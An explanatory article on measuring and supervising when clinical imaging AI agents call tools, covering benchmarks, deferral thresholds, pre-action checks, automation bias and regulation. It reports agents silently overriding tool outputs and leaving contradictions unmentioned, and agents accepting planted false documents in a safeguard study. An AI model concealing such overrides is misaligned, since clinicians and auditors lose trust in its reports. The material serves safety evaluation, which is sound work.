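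A log also doesn't show how the controller settled a disagreement. In one of RadAgent's published examples, the draft report mentions tiny lung nodules, and the classifier then returns a negative result for nodules, with a probability of 0.43. The final report keeps the nodules. That may be correct, since a classifier can easily miss very small ones, but the published reasoning doesn't mention the contradiction. A radiologist who reads the log can still see the contradiction and check the scan, whereas CT-Chat's report alone would not have revealed it.

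A controller can also correct a tool's error without saying so. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines agents that solve arithmetic problems with a calculator and sometimes replace its output with their own value in this way. An automatic check that looks for signs of verification can miss the correction. With arithmetic, an investigator can work out what the calculator should have returned and compare it with the actual output, the value the agent used and the final answer. With a chest film, the investigator doesn't know what the tool should have returned until a CT scan or the patient's later course shows it.

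The log contains everything needed to rerun the case, so an investigator can test directly whether the answer depended on a particular tool result. For example, they could replace the pneumothorax score of 0.71 with 0.05 and repeat the final step several times. If the controller still answers "yes" every time, its answer didn't depend on that score, even if its explanation cites the classifier.

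## Measuring whether an agent routes well

Judging an agent's routing takes reruns of a whole set of cases, not just of one case from the log.

### Three runs of every case

The test needs cases with a reliable answer, preferably from the hospital where the agent will work. For chest X-rays, the answer might come from a CT scan taken the same day or from the patient's later course. The procedure then goes like this:

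1. Clinicians decide how serious each kind of error would be, before anyone has seen a result.
2. The agent answers every case with its tools switched off.
3. It answers every case again with tools forced, meaning that it must make at least one call but still picks the tool.
4. It answers every case a third time with free choice.
5. The tester sorts the free-choice runs by type of call. If the agent called a tool, the tester compares its answer with the tools-off answer. If it answered directly, the tester compares its answer with the tools-forced one.
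6. The tester weights the errors by seriousness and adds them up.

Everything else has to stay the same across the three runs, including the image, the model version and the scoring rule. Each run needs several repeats to average out random variation.

The forced run is the weakest part of the procedure. Meissa's results suggest that a forced call may fail where a voluntary one would have worked, in which case the test would undercount missed calls. If there is time for a fourth run, an expert can prescribe the tools for each case. If the prescribed calls fix answers that the agent's own forced calls don't, that suggests the agent picks the wrong tools.

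A good test also includes some cases that none of the available tools can help with. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, created such cases by removing a whole category of tool, or by leaving only tools for the wrong body part or type of scan. The language models they tested were better at recognising that a task was impossible than at identifying what was missing.

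### An example with 200 cases

Suppose a hospital runs an agent on 200 films. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that its free-choice answer always matches its tools-forced answer when it calls a tool and its tools-off answer when it doesn't.

| Tools off | Tools forced | Cases | Agent called a tool | Agent answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 helpful calls | 12 missed calls |
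| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 harmful calls | 12 harms avoided |
| Right | Right | 110 | 36 unnecessary calls | 74 right answers, time saved |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 18 futile calls | 12 wrong answers |
| **Total** | | 200 | 90 | 110 |

The agent is right on 130 films (65%) with tools off, 150 (75%) with tools forced and 150 (75%) with free choice. Free choice beats no tools by 20 films because tool calls corrected 28 answers and spoiled 8. If calls were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 800 tests. The best estimate of the gain is 10 percentage points, but anything from about 4 to 16 would fit the data.

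The rates of missed and harmful calls can each be calculated in two ways. The intervals below use the Wilson method, a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit an observed count.

| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed calls, among cases a call would have corrected | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| Missed calls, among direct answers | 12 of 110 | 11% | 6% to 18% |
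| Harmful calls, among cases a call would have spoiled | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Harmful calls, among calls made | 8 of 90 | 9% | 5% to 17% |

A developer who wants to improve the routing needs the 30% and 40% rates, which measure how well the agent tells cases apart. The 11% is more useful to a doctor reading a direct answer, because it is the chance that a tool call would have corrected that answer.

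The agent called a tool on 45% of the films. If it had picked those films at random, it would have called on about 18 of the 40 films where a call helps and 9 of the 20 where a call harms. It called on 28 of the first group and 8 of the second. So it is good at finding films where a call helps, but there is little sign that it can avoid those where a call harms.

Free choice and always calling have the same accuracy in this example, so the comparison depends on how serious their errors are. They make the same mistake on 38 films. On 12 others, always calling turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one, and on another 12, free choice answers directly and misses a correction the tool would have made. Suppose the clinicians weight a missed disease that needs urgent treatment at 10 and every other error at 1. If 5 of free choice's 12 errors and 2 of always calling's 12 are missed urgent diseases,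 the total harm on those films is 57 for free choice (5 × 10 + 7) and 30 for always calling (2 × 10 + 10). The hospital should then prefer always calling, unless the delay from calling the tool on 110 more films matters more.

That conclusion is based on very few patients, though. If the counts had been 3 and 4 instead of 5 and 2, the scores would have been 39 and 48, and free choice would have done better.

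### How many cases are enough

Finding no missed calls in 100 cases can't rule out a true rate of about 3%. An agent that misses a needed call in 3% of all cases still has about a 4.8% chance (0.97^100) of missing none in 100. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases, so finding no missed calls in 300 cases lowers it to about 1%.

The reliability of a measured miss rate depends on how many cases gave the agent a chance to miss a needed call. In the invented hospital, a call would correct the answer in one case out of five, so a hundred cases would include about 20 that needed a call. An agent that made the call in all 20 might still miss up to 14% of needed calls in the long run. To lower that limit to 3%, the hospital would need about 500 cases with no missed calls.

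A random sample may contain too few cases of a dangerous disease to show how well the agent handles it. If 2% of films show a pneumothorax, 100 randomly chosen films contain about two. Testers can add films with a confirmed pneumothorax, but they then have to report the results for those films separately, because the disease is far more common among them than in the clinic.

### Scoring against a reference trajectory

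Many benchmarks instead compare the agent's calls with a reference trajectory, which takes only one run per case. This comparison can show at which step an agent went wrong and reveal right answers that had no evidence behind them.

But the reference trajectory may not be the only good route to the answer. Suppose the reference for the film with the small pneumothorax is to call the classifier and then the phrase-grounding model. An agent that spots the hair-thin line and correctly answers "yes" without calling either tool gets no marks for tool use. Another agent could make both calls, ignore the results and wrongly answer "no", yet get full marks for tool selection. The test with and without tools would count the first agent's direct answer as time saved and the second agent's answer as a mistake.

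*MedCTA*, a benchmark of 107 tasks from June 2026, gives an agent that answers before the end of the reference trajectory no credit for the steps it skipped. Its five tools are for reading text in an image, describing an image, describing one region of it, searching the web and doing arithmetic. None is a detector, segmenter or classifier trained on medical images, so the results apply only indirectly to agents like MedRAX.

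Its developers took existing questions about medical images, most of which a model could answer in one step, and rewrote them to require several. A language model drafted a reference trajectory for each question, then annotators corrected it and clinicians reviewed it. The drafting prompt required at least two tool calls, and the finished trajectories have two to four steps, so even a good direct answer can never match the reference.

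Some of the reference calls look unnecessary for a model with enough medical knowledge. In one task, the agent is shown a gallbladder with an extra sac and must name the organ and say whether the variant is common or rare. In the reference trajectory, the agent describes the image and then searches the web. A controller that can already classify duplicated gallbladders as rare doesn't need the search.

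Expert approval doesn't guarantee that the steps support the answer, either. In another task, about a neck MRI, the tools report a round airway in the middle with matching tissue on either side, and the approved answer is a coronal view (a slice seen from the front). But an airway normally looks round on a horizontal slice and like a vertical tube on a coronal one.

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of 18 models, at 31.54%, and 99.2% of all runs made fewer calls than the reference. The developers describe this as premature stopping. Some runs clearly did stop too early. In one, GPT-5.4 compared two sets of embryonic kidneys without calling any tool and reversed the main differences. But 64.2% of runs also contained a formatting or tool-call error, so some runs may have been short because the calls failed. The 99.2% therefore combines missed calls, which the agent should have made, with at least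 two other kinds: calls it tried and failed to make, and calls it didn't need.

There is little sign that following the reference led to right answers. Of about 2,030 runs, 10.7% ended in a right answer, compared with 8.6% of the 128 runs that started with the same tool as the reference. Only five runs matched the whole sequence of tools, and none ended in a right answer. Five runs are too few to support a conclusion, and the longer matches may come from harder tasks. Still, these results don't support using agreement with a reference as a stand-in for accuracy.

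### Why GPT-5.4 did better with no tools

*MedCTA* also includes runs in which the developers prescribed the right tool at each step and the model supplied the arguments and the final answer, as well as runs without tools. Only GPT-5.4 has a published score for every condition.

| Model | No tools | Tools prescribed | Choosing for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.74% | 49.50% | 31.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not reported | 66.40% | 31.32% |
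| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.65% | not reported | 23.08% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.84% | not reported | 25.87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | not reported | 49.50% | 21.64% |

Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score when it no longer had to choose the tools. The developers conclude that the models have enough medical ability but can't use it reliably when they have to run the tool-calling loop themselves. They also argue that the models score well without tools because recognising something in a single step is much easier than planning a series of steps.

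That explanation fits Claude Opus 4.6 well, but GPT-5.4 is harder to explain. Even with the right tools prescribed, so that it didn't have to plan which came next, GPT-5.4 got 12 fewer tasks right than it did with no tools. That gap could be partly chance. If it is real, poor tool choice can't be the whole problem, and something about using the tools must have made the answers worse.

The loop may have replaced the image with a description of it. According to the appendix, each agent receives the image along with the question. But the published prompt for the loop contains only text, and several of the 18 models, such as Mistral-7B and Phi-4, can't process images, so they must have relied on the tools' text output. The best open model in the loop was Qwen3-8B, which is also text-only. It scored 27.80%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models. That would be surprising if the Claude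 and Gemini models had received the image.

One of GPT-5.4's failures supports the same conclusion. The question was which type of venous thrombosis (a clot in a vein) a CT showed. The scan was of the abdomen, but before any tool had returned a result, GPT-5.4 described a chest CT with clots in the arteries of the lungs. It had added this interpretation to the arguments of its first tool call, which made the call fail. A model guessing from the question alone would be much more likely to make this mistake than one that could see the scan.

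If GPT-5.4 had the image in the no-tools runs but only descriptions of it in the loop, the drop from 60.74% to 31.54% mostly measures the effect of not seeing the image, and a hospital would learn little from it about routing.

The scoring may also have differed. The scores with no tools and with prescribed tools both correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 107, but the scores for agents choosing their own tools don't, which suggests partial credit or averaging. The 18 models' published scores average 18.9%, but the diagnostic table gives 10.7% for nearly the same runs, so at least two scoring methods must have been in use.

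The gain from prescribed tools needs similar caution. The model that drafted the reference trajectories, including the tools' outputs, had access to the correct answer, although annotators later ran the calls and reviewed them. The paper is unclear about whether the prescribed runs used these recorded outputs or fresh ones. If they used the recorded ones, the right answer may have been easier to find in them than in outputs from the agent's own tool calls.

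The prescribed-tool results are decent evidence that poor control of the loop lowers accuracy, since a 35-point gain is hard to attribute entirely to other causes. They don't show how much of the loss comes from routing. The developers could find out by attaching the image in every condition, using one scoring rule, and publishing the results task by task. With only 107 tasks, a score near 31% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the order of the top few models means very little.

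The leaderboard on the *MedCTA* project page covers the same 18 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones, and formatting errors are the kind of failure that tends to disappear first in newer models. The 31.54% is therefore a poor guide to what an agent built today would score.

### What counting bad calls can and can't predict

Calls with a nonexistent tool name or the wrong arguments are easy to count automatically. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted them in *CT-Flow* for models that answered 300 multiple-choice questions about chest CT scans, using tools to move through the scan, measure it and outline organs.

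| Model | Calls per question | Wrong tool names per 100 questions | Wrong arguments per 100 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 40.7 | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.7 | 10.0 | 45.1 | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.2 | 96.9 | 38.5 | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning | 7.5 | 2.7 | 28.2 | 43.0% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | no tools | no tools | no tools | 47.0% |

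Qwen3-VL-8B got a tool name wrong on almost every question and had the lowest accuracy here. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of its naming errors and raised its accuracy by almost 18 points, but the training also taught it about CT, so the gain may not come only from better naming. Among the models that can already format a call, error counts are a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.2 made the fewest errors but was less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, which made many more. Hulu-Med-7B, a specialist medical model, beat all of them without calling any tools.

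The error counts may better predict how much a model gains from tools. Gu and colleagues also ran some of the models on slices of the scan, without tools. Compared with those runs, tools raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 14 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 10, and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by about 3. Ranking the three models by naming errors gives the same order. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and the tools also let a model see parts of the scan that the slices left out, so the gains don't come from good routing alone.

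Correctly formatted calls can still go wrong when one depends on another. In a revised version of their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated tools that always worked, and added more and more irrelevant ones. With 12 to 15 tools, its choices matched the right tools 81.5% of the time. With 169, that fell to 61.7%, while the rate at which it completed the planned steps halved, from 85.6% to 42.5%. The model often lost track of which result belonged in which later call. A test that checks only the choice of tool would miss most of the decline in completed steps.

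### Auditing the calls an agent didn't make

Counts of bad calls leave out the calls that never happened. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMedBench*, include both in their test of AI doctors that hold online consultations with simulated patients. The agents' tools open documents, score questionnaires, and record prescriptions, referrals and follow-up plans. An audit of each consultation looks for five kinds of fault:

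- a required call that the agent left out
- a redundant or unnecessary call
- a call at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- a call made before its preconditions were met
- arguments that don't fit the tool

An agent can fail by never opening a relevant document it knows about. Most tests of tool use would miss this failure because the agent made no faulty call.

The audit doesn't count every missed call as an omission, though. The AI judge is instructed to check only whether the agent followed the rules for using its tools, not whether a test or drug was the right one. It must base each fault on something that happened in the consultation, and it can't deduct marks just because a call would have been a good idea. The audit can therefore catch an agent that promises a referral and never records it, but failing to realise that the patient needs a referral falls under a separate score, which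 compares the final care plan with one that physicians have reviewed.

These results cover three of the models on 579 public cases. To pass on tool use, an agent must also write a correctly formatted clinical note, keep its records consistent with the conversation, and avoid technical errors.

| Model | Care plan passed | Tool use passed | Calls appropriate | Note correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
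| GPT-6 Astra | 30.2% | 87.9% | 95% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 12.6% | 74% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 43.1% | 4.6% | 44% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best care plans but the worst result for tool use. Much of its low score comes from badly formatted notes, which a hospital could probably fix with a small program. Its 26% failure rate on calls is more worrying, because a missing referral can leave a patient without care. A single score for tool use doesn't distinguish these problems, so anyone comparing agents needs separate scores for note formatting and calls.

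GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that the best current models mostly avoid the basic failures that were most common in *MedCTA*. No tool returned an error in 99% of its consultations. But these tools handle paperwork rather than images, so its score doesn't measure whether it would discount a pneumothorax classifier's output when it should.

Audits like this depend on a consistent judge. When Zhu and colleagues had the same consultations scored three times, the verdict on whether the calls were appropriate stayed the same in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent. A consistent judge can still disagree with clinicians. In *MedCTA*, a clinician and an AI judge scored the reasoning of four models. They ranked the models in the same order for faithfulness to the evidence, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but their scores differed by 17.5 points on average. Their rankings hardly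 agreed on whether the models made good use of the images and tool results.

Comparing answers with and without tools doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's reasoning, provided the diagnosis is known and the question has a definite answer. Of these measures, a count of helpful, harmful and missed calls, weighted by seriousness, is the closest to clinical usefulness. No measure in these benchmarks has been checked against patient outcomes, and all the benchmarks evaluate only the agent's output. In a hospital, a doctor then reads that output and may catch a wrong answer or be persuaded by it.

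## Supervising routing in clinical use

A hospital using an imaging agent can't run every live case both with and without tools, because a doctor is waiting for the answer and nobody yet knows the diagnosis. Most supervision therefore happens before the agent is used with patients, starting with a list of tool calls it must not skip.

### Calls the agent may not skip

Requiring the agent to call the imaging tool makes sense when missing a finding would do serious harm and the tool has prevented more harm than it caused on the hospital's own films. Pneumothorax is an obvious candidate for this rule.

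Ordinary software, not the controller, should decide whether the rule applies. It can read the type of film from the image file and the reason for it from the doctor's order, then run the classifier whatever the question was. If the rule instead depended on the word "pneumothorax" in the question, the classifier would not run for a patient whose doctor asked only whether a feeding tube was in the right place.

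A person also has to see the tool's result, since a controller can call the tool and then not use the result. The system could show the result beside the agent's answer whenever the two conflict. But the list of compulsory calls has to stay short, because doctors who see several false alarms a day will probably stop reading the alerts. When only 2% of films show disease, the hypothetical detector raises more than five false alarms for every true one.

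### Local tests and a silent run

The hospital next tests the agent on the hospital's stored images with tools turned off, with tool use forced, and with the agent free to choose. It then runs the agent silently on live cases, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls "shadow deployment" in an August 2026 discussion paper. The agent's outputs are recorded but hidden from the people treating the patient, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared.

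A silent run on live cases exposes problems that a test set leaves out, such as a missing earlier film or a tool that times out. It is also the best chance to count missed tool calls, because nobody is waiting for the answer, so the software can run every tool the agent skipped.

A hospital that takes 100 chest films a day, with a pneumothorax on 2% of them, would need 150 days to collect the 300 confirmed cases that could show a miss rate below about 1%.

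A silent run can't show how doctors will respond to the agent. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, quotes the FDA's suggestion that the right comparison depends on intended use, and may be the clinician and device working as a team or the device alone. A hospital that plans to have doctors check the agent's answers therefore also needs a test in which doctors check them.

### Choosing when to defer

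The silent run can also help the hospital decide which cases the agent should pass to a clinician. Suppose the run covered 1,000 films, and the agent gave each answer an uncertainty score from 0 to 1 and got 90 answers wrong. The hospital wants to send every film at or above some score to a radiologist. Assume that radiologists correct 80% of the agent's wrong answers that they review and change 2% of its right ones to wrong ones.

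| Defer at or above | Films sent | Agent's errors among them | Net errors avoided | Extra films per extra error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 30.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 65 | 48.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 80 | 55.6 | 34 |
| 0 (every film) | 1,000 | 90 | 53.8 | no gain |

If a radiologist needs three minutes per film, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 takes about 26 minutes of radiologist time for each extra error avoided. Lowering it again to 0.2 takes about an hour and 40 minutes per extra error avoided, so a hospital short of radiologists might well stop at 0.4. Total errors would then fall from 90 to about 42, of which 25 would be on the 750 films that the agent kept.

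Sending every film to the radiologists is slightly worse than sending half the films. The agent got only 10 of the other 500 wrong, and the radiologists would correct 8 of those but change about 10 right answers to wrong ones. The rule for tool calls also applies to sending films to radiologists.

The table counts all errors equally, regardless of severity. If four of the 10 errors with the lowest uncertainty scores are missed pneumothoraces, no practical threshold will catch them. Compulsory imaging tool calls protect better against such errors. The hospital can also set a lower uncertainty threshold for "no" answers about urgent diseases.

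The chosen threshold also needs checking on fresh cases. With 25 errors in 750 cases, the measured error rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, tested a deferral threshold on 613 heart cases. Their system, HetMedAgent, combines GPT-4o with two specialist models, one for ECGs and one for reports of heart ultrasound scans. Its uncertainty score is the average of three quantities:

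- 1 minus the confidence of the most confident specialist model
- the average disagreement between the specialists
- how little each step of the written reasoning resembles the one before

A threshold of 0.5 sent 114 cases (18.6%) to a clinician, and the system did better on the cases it kept than on those it deferred. Wang and colleagues then made the threshold adjustable, raising it by 0.001 each time the clinician accepted the system's decision and lowering it by 0.001 each time the clinician changed it. This version deferred 97 cases. The clinician was simulated using the recorded correct answers.

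With real clinicians, the moving threshold would stop drifting only when they changed half of the decisions they received, regardless of how much harm the errors did. Cases the system kept would not affect it. If a tired radiologist approved wrong answers, the threshold would rise and give the system more freedom. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for clinical severity and that real feedback would be noisier.

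A score like this has a further problem when the agent can skip its tools, because two of the score's three parts come from the specialists' outputs. When the agent answers directly, the score depends only on how coherent the agent's reasoning is, so a confident, well-written wrong answer may be rated very safe. An agent that fails to call a tool it needs could then also fail to defer the case.

### Checking actions before they take effect

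Some agents also write to the patient's record or tell colleagues that a task is finished. A wrong entry or message can mislead people who never saw the agent's answer, so it makes sense to check each action before the software carries it out.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested such checks in a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin in October 2026. They wrote 48 synthetic scenarios in which an agent had to do one of three jobs:

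- record who had been told about a finding
- draft the radiology part of a cancer case conference
- update the status of a recommended follow-up scan

Of the scenarios, 43 also had a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible falsehood, such as a transfer letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side. Six agents worked through all 91 versions under each of three levels of safeguard, for a total of 1,638 episodes. An error counted as high-severity if it could immediately affect a patient's care.

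| Safeguard | Episodes with a high-severity error | Actions blocked | Blocked actions that would have caused no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | none | not applicable |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 64% |
| The same, plus a language-model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 68% |

The drop of 2.8 points with fixed rules could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The drop of 6.2 points with both layers is more convincing (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5), but it comes from pooling all six agents, and no single agent showed a clear effect. The choice of agent made more difference than the safeguards. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. A Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

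One episode shows the rules at their best. A CT scan had revealed an unexpected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, and the record didn't show that anyone had passed this on. GLM-5.3 found a report on the previous day's X-ray, which had shown fluid around the lung, and someone had already phoned the doctors about that. It listed the fluid in the CT summary as a communicated finding, so a reader might have assumed that the treating doctors also knew about the CT result. A rule blocked the entry because the report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the entry and asked for someone to report the embolism in person.

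Rules of this kind can check that a source exists, is current and belongs to the right examination, but not that it is true. Even with both layers, 17.4% of the versions with a false document ended in a high-severity error. The agents that erred had mostly read the false document and treated it as true. Agents opened the document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, equally often whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the erroneous written statements cited it.

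With both layers, the checks also made 404 unnecessary blocks in 546 episodes, or roughly 12 for each episode spared a high-severity error. The agents could revise a blocked action, and their success at the tasks didn't measurably fall, but in a hospital a person would have to review some of those blocks. In one of the pneumothorax episodes, the checks needlessly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent asked for clarification and finished without a high-severity error, but the summary never went into the record.

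Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two agents, but this didn't reduce errors further. They suspect that the remaining errors come from false content that looks well supported, which a more capable checker may also accept.

The agents in the study used only text records and chose no imaging tools, so its percentages can't be used to predict how often checks would stop a routing error. The limitation probably applies to imaging agents too, since a rule can't detect whether a classifier's score is correct.

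### What a human reviewer catches

Most plans for clinical AI rely on a doctor to catch the software's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how well this works when the software's suggestion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, each shown with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

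| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The experiment was harsher than ordinary practice, because a good tool wouldn't be wrong on 30% of cases, and neighbouring grades don't always lead to different care. The result is still strong evidence against treating a radiologist's signature as an independent check.

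Doctors can nevertheless do better with AI than without it when the AI is usually right. PRAIM, a study published in 2025, followed 463,094 women through breast screening at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used AI, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

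These results are compatible because PRAIM measured the overall effect of good advice that contained some errors, while Dratsch and colleagues isolated the effect of the errors. A hospital needs to know both, and it can measure the effect of errors by giving its own radiologists practice cases that include wrong answers from the agent.

It may help to have the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer can't influence it. This takes as long as reading without the agent, so it suits deferred cases better than routine ones. For routine cases, Eminovic and colleagues suggest aiming human review at the statements that automatic checks can't verify. Reviewers also need to see what the tools returned, since an agent's explanation often leaves out what changed its answer.

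Reviewers can usually spot a bad tool call if they look, because it leaves a tool name, arguments and a result. A radiologist who sees a "pneumothorax" box drawn around a collarbone will reject it in seconds. When the agent should have called a tool but answered directly, the reviewer sees only a sentence such as "No pneumothorax is visible". The agent writes the same sentence about hundreds of normal films, so nothing marks this case as one to check. To find the mistake, the radiologist would have to read the film from scratch, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

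### Logging the calls that didn't happen

An ordinary log records what the agent did. To show omissions, it must also record which tools were available, which compulsory rules applied and which relevant tools the agent did not call. Software can run the skipped tools afterwards.

Suppose the agent answers "no pneumothorax" directly on 1,000 films, and five of them do show one. The hypothetical detector examines all 1,000 overnight and flags four or five of the misses, along with about 100 films that show no pneumothorax. A radiologist who rereads the 104 or so flagged films will probably find nearly all the misses, whereas rereading 104 films at random would find one at most about half the time. The overnight check has to run soon enough to call the patient back. If it keeps finding missed pneumothoraces, the detector call belongs on the compulsory list.

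This method can't catch a case that the detector also misses. A person still needs to do a full reading for a small random sample of direct answers, preferably someone who hasn't seen what the agent wrote.

Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the diagnosis. If the agent called the classifier on 60% of chest films last week and 30% this week, either the agent or the mix of patients has changed. Changes in the share of cases it defers and in how often clinicians overrule it are also warning signs.

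### Retesting after an update

An agent can change even if its controller's weights stay the same. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and orchestration logic among the parts whose changes can alter a device over time. A change to any of these could affect when the agent calls a tool.

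The hospital may not know that the model has changed. Eminovic and colleagues noted that OpenAI offered no dated version of GPT-6.1-Sol, one of their six agents, so OpenAI could update the model without changing its name. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. In 2024, it also asked the FDA whether rerunning a test set every night would be enough to detect a supplier's unannounced changes.

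A retest uses the same stored cases as before and compares the answers case by case. Suppose that after an update, 12 of 300 answers go from right to wrong and 5 go from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven, so it is weak evidence that the agent got worse overall. But if six of the 12 are pneumothorax films on which the agent used to call the classifier and now answers directly, the hospital has good reason to hold the update back.

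Updating a tool also requires a retest. A new version of the classifier might give 0.71 to films that used to score 0.5, and the controller would still interpret the scores as it did before. A controller that has learned which of two tools to rely on, as TEA-CXA did, might keep relying on the same one after an update makes the other better.

Performance can also decline without an update, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules for manufacturers require new verification after a design change but not after gradual drift. A hospital therefore needs to retest on its own schedule as well as after each update.

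### What US and EU rules cover

Neither the US nor the EU has a rule specifically for software that decides when to run separately cleared imaging tools. Both would probably treat most of this software as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software that leaves the judgement to a clinician, but not software intended to analyse medical images.

The FDA describes its current thinking in its August 18, 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Public comments closed on October 19.

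According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the language model inside it. By the same reasoning, clearance for a pneumothorax classifier wouldn't cover an agent that decides which films to send to it. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

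The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents that use outside tools and notes that some of these agents may not be medical devices. It asks whether they need extra evaluation, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists external tool use and fewer opportunities for human review among the concerns. According to Innolitics' summary, the FDA might test abilities including planning within safe limits, recognising a tool's error and stopping for a person before an irreversible step. An agent could pass tests of all three and still fail to call a tool it needed.

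The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has campaigned for this, argues that monitoring catches failures that no study could predict. That holds only for failures that somebody notices, and ordinary monitoring is worst at finding cases where an agent should have called a tool but didn't. For an agent that routes its own cases, this approach therefore looks safe only if the monitoring includes running the tools the agent skipped.

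Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve planned updates in advance. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the agency issued its final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" on August 18, 2025. The FDA has also asked the public how to handle changes that the language model's supplier makes on its own.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a device intended for use with other devices to be safe as part of the whole combination. This seems to cover a controller and its tools, but the regulation sets no test for routing. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and generally counts AI in medical devices as high-risk. Those duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment now in force, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them, and the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL gives the new date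 for medical devices as August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The duties may change again before then, because the European Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

None of these rules sets an acceptable rate of missed tool calls or specifically assigns responsibility when an agent fails to call an available, certified tool that would have found the disease. A hospital that buys an agent would be wise to assign that responsibility in the contract.

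### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

European certifiers have already approved one imaging AI to report some examinations without a reviewer. In September 2026, Vara, the Berlin company whose software was tested in the PRAIM study, announced that its product may report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. According to the company's press release, the certificate is Class IIb under the Medical Device Regulation (Vara, 2026). The permission covers only examinations in organised screening that the software classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads every other examination.

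Vara's software may finish alone only the cases it rates as safest. This is a strict form of deferral threshold, although the software isn't a language model choosing among tools. A monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading if these measures move outside set limits. As with missed tool calls, the weak point is that if the software wrongly clears a cancer, there may be no sign of it until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

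The evidence for this mode is weaker than PRAIM's size suggests. The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested radiologists reading with AI support, not AI reporting alone, and that Vara hasn't named the body that certified the mode. Screening programmes don't have to adopt it, and Vara doesn't expect them to do so immediately.

There is even less evidence on agents that choose their own tools. Ardic (2026), a November review of clinical AI agents, found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept systems, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. The published tests of MedRAX, Meissa and TEA-CXA all used stored images with known answers, so they don't show what happens to patients when such an agent decides which films its tools will examine.
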